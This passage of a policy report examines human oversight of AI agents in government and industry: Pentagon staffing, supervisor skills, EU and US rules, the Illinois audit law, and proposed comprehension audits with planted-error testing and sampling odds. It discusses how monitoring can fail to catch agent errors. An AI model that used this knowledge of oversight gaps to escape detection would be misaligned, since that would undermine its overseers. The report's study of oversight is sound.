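The clinical studies suggest that evaluators should score bids before seeing the AI's output. This would take less time if only one of the five evaluators did it for each bid. That evaluator could notice what the AI's summary left out, and the selecting official could read the original text wherever the evaluator and the AI disagree. To find out whether this works, the agency would have to plant errors in some summaries, because a low rate of overruling the AI could mean either that the tool is accurate or that nobody is checking.

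### Fewer people to do the checking

All of this takes staff, and several of the relevant offices don't have enough. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reviews how the Pentagon oversees the safety and trustworthiness of its AI. Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the central office responsible for this oversight had filled three of its 10 authorised posts that month. The military services and agencies do most of the oversight work themselves, and the central office gives them guidance and policy.

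A Pentagon council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's findings. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that working together would have helped them solve problems they had during that time. GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output. Someone responsible for a system ought to know whether anyone will monitor it, though these ten selected systems can't represent all 378.

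The Pentagon has also cut the office that independently oversees operational testing, which checks whether weapon systems work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the change would make the forces more efficient. The office had 173 programs to oversee, so the cut would have left almost six programs per civilian post, up from between one and two. The comparison is rough because the office also has military staff and later regained some civilian staff.

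GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more programs than they could handle, and some had to oversee types of weapons outside their expertise. Staff told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. These employees had an interest in defending their office, but their concern is reasonable, because an overseer who doesn't know how a system should behave will find it hard to tell whether its tests were adequate.

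It is much less clear how many acquisition staff the government lost in 2025. McCreary and Stock say that Army leaders discussed the effect of a programme that paid federal employees to resign, but don't say how many of the Army's contracting professionals left. The Pentagon may not know the full effect either. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that the department had no plan to review the effects of its civilian cuts. The department also hasn't fully carried out GAO's earlier recommendation to define and identify its AI workforce, so it would struggle to say how many people it has available to supervise AI.

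In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, says agencies can't have people approve everything AI does because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He would let agents work without a person only under strict conditions, including minimal access, continuous monitoring and a good system for managing risk. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun and argued for keeping humans in the loop.

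Rojas's conditions make sense for an agent that could damage a network, because restricted access limits the harm even when nobody is watching. They do little for an agent that evaluates bids. It can leave a weekend exclusion out of its evaluation without special access, and a monitoring system would detect nothing unusual. If an agency has too few people to check such evaluations, using AI for fewer of them would be safer.

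## The skills required, and whether training works

Official rules and training programmes mostly focus on general AI literacy, which is only a small part of what someone needs to supervise a coding agent. A few experiments suggest that better-designed review and practice with AI failures make people check more carefully, but the experiments were short and most didn't involve code. A proposal from October 2026 would test supervisors by having them explain what their agents built.

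### Skills that people can demonstrate

An employer could test each of a supervisor's main skills with a short exercise. These examples use the government payment program:

| Skill | Exercise that shows it |
|---|---|
| Writing a specification that can be checked | Turn "don't pay anyone twice" into a rule with six example invoices, each marked "pay" or "refuse" |
| Deciding what to delegate | Sort ten jobs into those an agent can do alone, those that need approval and those a person should do, with reasons |
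| Reading unfamiliar code | Follow one invoice through code you have never seen, and predict what happens if its currency is missing |
| Designing tests that could fail | Write a test that passes on the correct code and fails when someone puts the duplicate-payment bug back |
| Judging when to trust an output | Decide which of ten agent reports to accept and how to check the others, before learning which were wrong |
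| Domain knowledge | Notice that the program treats credit notes, which reduce what the agency owes, as bills to pay |
| Stopping and reversing an agent | On a practice system, halt an agent halfway through changing supplier records and restore the originals |

The test-writing exercise has to include the bug because a test that passes on the code both with and without the bug can't detect it. Agents can write many such tests, and a long list of passes looks reassuring.

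Much domain knowledge, unlike the other skills, doesn't transfer between jobs. An engineer who moves from payments to aircraft software can still write good tests, but has to learn new rules. Few people will have every skill in the table, and they may not need to. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight shared by several people, in which domain experts judge the output and developers monitor the technical side. When a government buys payments software, a payments clerk and an engineer could review it together. The clerk wouldn't need to read code if the engineer could turn the clerk's knowledge into tests.

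Whoever does the checking also needs the authority to act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. An engineer who passes the last exercise still can't shut down a live agent without permission.

Auditors need most of these skills too, plus three of their own:

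| Skill | Exercise that shows it |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Choose 50 of 3,000 merged changes so that the sample covers the riskiest ones and still supports an estimate for the rest |
| Tracing records | Follow one wrong payment back through the release, the approval and the agent's instruction to the original requirement |
| Independence | Turn down an audit of work you helped supervise, and report a finding that will delay a release |

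The sampling exercise is harder than it looks because someone who picks only risky changes will find more errors but can't say how common errors are overall. The usual solution is to draw two samples, one from the risky changes and one at random from the rest, and to report the results separately.

These lists are inferred from the kinds of errors supervisors miss. Researchers still need to show which skills best predict how many errors someone catches.

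### How this differs from AI literacy

The US Labor Department defines AI literacy as a set of basic competencies for using and evaluating AI, especially generative AI, responsibly, according to THE Journal's *Department of Labor Report Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026). A literate worker knows, for example, that a chatbot can invent a source and that confidential files don't belong in a public tool. Accountants and nurses need this knowledge as much as engineers do.

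An AI literacy course can teach someone in an afternoon that an agent's tests may contain the same mistake as its code. A supervisor also has to be able to write the missing test that would catch the mistake, which takes practice and some knowledge of the program. A certificate in AI literacy is therefore weak evidence that someone can supervise an agent.

### EU rules after the 2026 amendments

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with people's ability to use and oversee AI. In July 2026, the EU weakened one and postponed the other.

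Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Since 27 July 2026, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has required them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said they relaxed the duty because it didn't suit every kind of company and burdened small ones.

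Article 4 doesn't require employers to run standardised courses, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer, according to the *AI literacy* page of Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator still advises employers to keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It suggests training in three stages: the basics, then the organisation's own AI systems and their risks, then the needs of each role. An employer could teach every skill in the first table at the third stage, but could probably comply with Article 4 without teaching any.

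The weaker duty is defensible for literacy because there is no agreed test of whether a whole workforce has enough of it, but it would be a poor standard for someone who approves changes to a payment system.

Article 14 is about the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems. Its current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to provide these systems in a way that enables overseers to:

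- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

This is much closer to supervision than Article 4, and it includes two skills from the first table, judging an output and stopping the system. It doesn't mention writing specifications, designing tests or deciding what to delegate. The duty to keep overseers "aware" of automation bias also seems weak, because people can know about a bias and still have it.

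Article 14, the EU's main rule on human oversight, doesn't apply to anyone yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to safety-related AI in regulated products. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems for public authorities that are already on the market by then have until August 2030. Even after that, the rule probably won't cover most coding agents or tools for scoring bids, because neither is normally a listed use or a safety component. An agent that writes ordinary payment software, for example, could fall outside it.

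### What US frameworks ask for

The Labor Department's framework is voluntary. Zagger (2026), in *New DOL Guidance Encourages Employer AI Literacy Training*, says it encourages employers to give all employees baseline skills through hands-on training. According to the department, it has five content areas and seven teaching principles, and industries can adapt it to different roles. Because it is a baseline for the whole workforce, it reasonably leaves skills such as reading code and designing software tests to more specialised training.

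Defence acquisition has had a more specialised list since 2020. Researchers at the RAND Corporation reviewed existing lists, spoke to industry experts and drafted 13 competencies, which workshops with Pentagon specialists helped expand to 48 (Robson, Triezenberg and colleagues, 2020, *Software Acquisition Workforce Initiative for the Department of Defense*). Several would help someone supervise an agent. For example, "capabilities elicitation" means finding out what users need, which comes before any specification, and "configuration and version control" makes it possible to undo a change. The list includes AI as something engineers might build into a product, but it doesn't cover supervising coding agents, which didn't exist yet.

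The 48 competencies were also only a draft. To validate them, the Pentagon would have had to ask its software acquisition staff which ones mattered in their jobs, but it hadn't defined who those staff were. Software wasn't an official career field, so the people who bought it were spread across several others. The Pentagon hasn't fully identified its AI workforce either.

Defence-funded universities have since written competency frameworks for other kinds of work. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Transforming the Defense Workforce Through Policy, Skills, and Culture* lists five, which cover technical leadership, systems engineering, megaproject leadership, mission engineering and digital engineering. None is specifically about overseeing AI, although some of the systems engineering skills presumably apply to it.

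The newest requirement is for cybersecurity staff. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Mark Gorak, a senior official in the Pentagon's technology office, announced in November that AI training will become mandatory for all 79 cybersecurity roles. The workforce numbers about 240,000, and Gorak says it is 24,000 people short. The article doesn't describe what the courses will teach, so they could cover anything from basic AI literacy to checking an agent's work.

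Gorak's plans for hiring may be more useful than the training requirement. Candidates will do the job's actual tasks in a simulated network, with a strict time limit and AI to help. Gorak doesn't care about their "30 years of experience". By contrast, Robson and colleagues reviewed industry practice and found that previous experience was among the strongest signs that a candidate would succeed in software engineering. Both views make sense, because experience is a reasonable guide to skill but is less necessary when employers can test the skill directly. But a timed test mostly rewards finishing the tasks. To find good supervisors, the Pentagon would also have to give candidates faulty AI output and see whether they notice the faults.

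| Framework | Who it covers | Supervisory skills it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 4 | Anyone using AI for an organisation | None by name | Every skill in the first table, unless the employer adds it |
| EU Article 14 | Overseers of high-risk AI | Judging outputs, stopping the system | Specifications, delegation, test design |
| US Labor Department | All workers | Evaluating outputs | Skills specific to software |
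| RAND's 2020 draft | Defence software staff | Finding out users' needs, version control | Supervising coding agents |
| Pentagon's 2026 requirement | Cybersecurity staff | Not announced | Not announced |

### Who is qualified to audit

Illinois will soon need people who can audit the largest AI companies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's law, signed in July 2026, as the first in any US state to require independent audits of AI developers. It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits start in January 2028. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company at the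 revenue threshold, those are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor will check whether the company complies with the part of the law on "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor will report on compliance and make recommendations. The audit doesn't necessarily involve reading code or judging whether engineers supervised their agents properly. If a company's framework made no promises about code review, the company could pass even if its staff had approved thousands of changes they hadn't read.

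Even this audit requires someone who understands both AI development and auditing and doesn't depend on the company for work. Few people meet all three conditions. Accountants know how to sample and trace records, but most have never trained a model. Specialist AI evaluators have the technical knowledge, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that they are few and new, and mostly rely on AI companies for access. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get access next time. With only a handful of companies to audit, losing one client could also be serious.

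A professional certificate earned by exam can show that someone knows the standards and the common risks, but not that they would notice a wrongly approved change in an unfamiliar code base. It also doesn't make them independent of the company that pays them. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers one such certificate, Advanced in AI Audit, to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification.

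Certificates for companies have a different weakness from those for auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues explain that this standard tests whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand what they are building.

Gillian Hadfield, one of Bodkin's co-authors, and Jack Clark have proposed that governments license private firms to verify AI developers' compliance. A licence could require a minimum level of technical skill, and the government could withdraw it from firms that are lenient with their clients. Bodkin and colleagues add that auditors would be most independent if the companies they audit couldn't choose them. Gaube and colleagues list who is qualified to oversee AI as a question researchers still need to answer.

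### Warnings, practice and better review routines

Warnings can help if they identify the parts of an AI's output that are likely to be wrong. The traffic lights that helped physicians judge ChatGPT's recommendations probably worked by identifying suspect answers. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers made faster and better-targeted edits when an AI tool highlighted the parts of its code suggestions that were most likely to need editing. Highlighting the parts that the model had been least likely to generate didn't have this benefit. A model can assign a low probability to a variable name that doesn't matter and a high probability to a rule that is wrong.

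Letting trainees experience failures also seems to help. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the adviser failing during training later checked more of the relevant information before following its advice, though their checking was still incomplete. The experiment was small, but its result fits the accounts of AI users who began checking again after a visible mistake. A course can provide that experience at lower cost than a failure in a live payment system.

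An experiment also supports having people judge first. For *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make decisions about meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some designs made people think before they could rely on the advice, for example by having them answer first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation, but they also gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. A company that chooses its review tools based on which ones engineers like could therefore end up with less effective ones.

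Airports use planted errors to keep baggage screeners alert. Software inserts images of fake weapons into some scans and notifies the screener afterwards. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, suggests why this might work. Several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed, but a short burst of practice helped. During the practice, targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. They then stayed more willing to report a target when targets became rare again, although the practice had to be repeated.

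That could translate fairly easily to code review. An engineer might spend ten minutes each Monday reviewing a few short practice changes, half of them faulty, before starting on the real queue. Planting errors in real pull requests takes more care, but it also measures how well reviewers are doing.

Estimating the detection rate precisely takes many planted errors. If reviewers find 10 out of 20, the estimated rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If they find 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40–60%. A small team would have to collect results for months and couldn't reliably rank individual reviewers.

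Changing the tools is another possibility, though the best trial so far was inconclusive. Chou and colleagues built an interface that shows a program as a map of its functions and highlights what the coding agent has just changed. They randomly assigned eight developers to use the map with a chat window and eight to use only the chat window. All 16 completed three tasks that built on one another, then answered questions about the project.

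The two groups' main comprehension scores were similar. The group with the map better understood how the parts of the project were related and worked at a steadier pace, but also found the work more mentally demanding and trusted the agent less. Lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted the agent too much before, and the study didn't count how many of the agent's errors they caught. With eight people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The map still seems worth testing on larger projects, where it is harder to remember how everything fits together.

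The experiments don't show how long these benefits last, because they measured people soon after the training or while the new design was in use. Wolfe and colleagues found that practice had to be repeated, which suggests that one annual course wouldn't be enough. Changes to the routine, such as hiding the AI's review until the engineer has finished their own, may have longer-lasting effects because they don't depend on anyone remembering the training.

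### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. The proposal is for companies building the most advanced AI, where agents now do much of the research, but they think a version for ordinary software is worth developing.

The auditors would first learn how the company's systems work and follow its projects. They would choose a "contribution", such as a new dataset or a finished experiment, which might include hundreds of commits. They would read the code and records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody had time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, they would ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it could fail. The team could use AI to find and display code, but not to answer the questions.

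For the duplicate-invoice check, an auditor might ask what happens when a supplier cancels an invoice and reissues it under the same number. A team that understood its program could answer from memory or by working it out from the code, but a team that had only read the agent's description probably couldn't.

For each important point, at least one team member would have to give an adequate answer. Teams wouldn't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since often nobody knows. The result would be a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would pause any release that depended on the work until the team had fixed the gap. A department that failed repeatedly could lose its right to release anything. Individuals wouldn't face discipline or worse performance reviews, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to cheat.

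#### How many audits it takes

The audits would cover only a sample of the company's work. If the auditors choose at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of work that would fail)^(number of audits)

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
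| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a company no longer understood 25% of its work, 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly reveal the problem. If it no longer understood 5%, those audits would have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure, or 50% if the auditors recognised only four out of five failures. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some projects at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review.

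#### What the audits would cost

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours on it, mostly in meetings, not counting time to train the auditors and give them access. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, so 17 audits a quarter would take roughly one and a half full-time auditors.

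A large AI company could easily afford this. Finding auditors may be harder, because they need to know as much as the engineers they question, and AI companies would probably want to hire them too. The largest cost could be delays after a failure, which the estimate leaves out because the pilot wouldn't stop any releases. A company racing its competitors would have good reason to set an easy standard or choose lenient auditors. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, and see outside rules that bind every competitor as the strongest protection.

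#### Whether they would work

The audits might make people more careful even when no auditor is present. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so a company can't assume announcing an audit would have the same effect.

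If almost every team in the pilot passed, that could mean the staff understand their work very well or that the questions are too easy. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot couldn't tell these apart. It would mainly test whether the process is practical and whether two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time.

An auditor could also test the team on work it is known not to understand, such as a component whose authors have all left. If the team passed that part too, the questions would be too easy.

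Understanding a program is also different from catching its errors. A team could explain every line of its check for duplicate invoices and still believe, wrongly, that suppliers never reuse an invoice number. The auditors would notice the mistake only if one of them knew that suppliers sometimes do. Planting errors in the program measures detection more directly, but it doesn't show whether anyone could repair the program in an emergency, so a company with important software might want to test both understanding and detection.

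The Illinois law may offer a way to introduce the audits without new legislation. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that AI companies write the pass standard and the consequences of failing into their published safety frameworks. If a company did that, the independent auditors who start work in 2028 would presumably have to check whether it had kept its promise.
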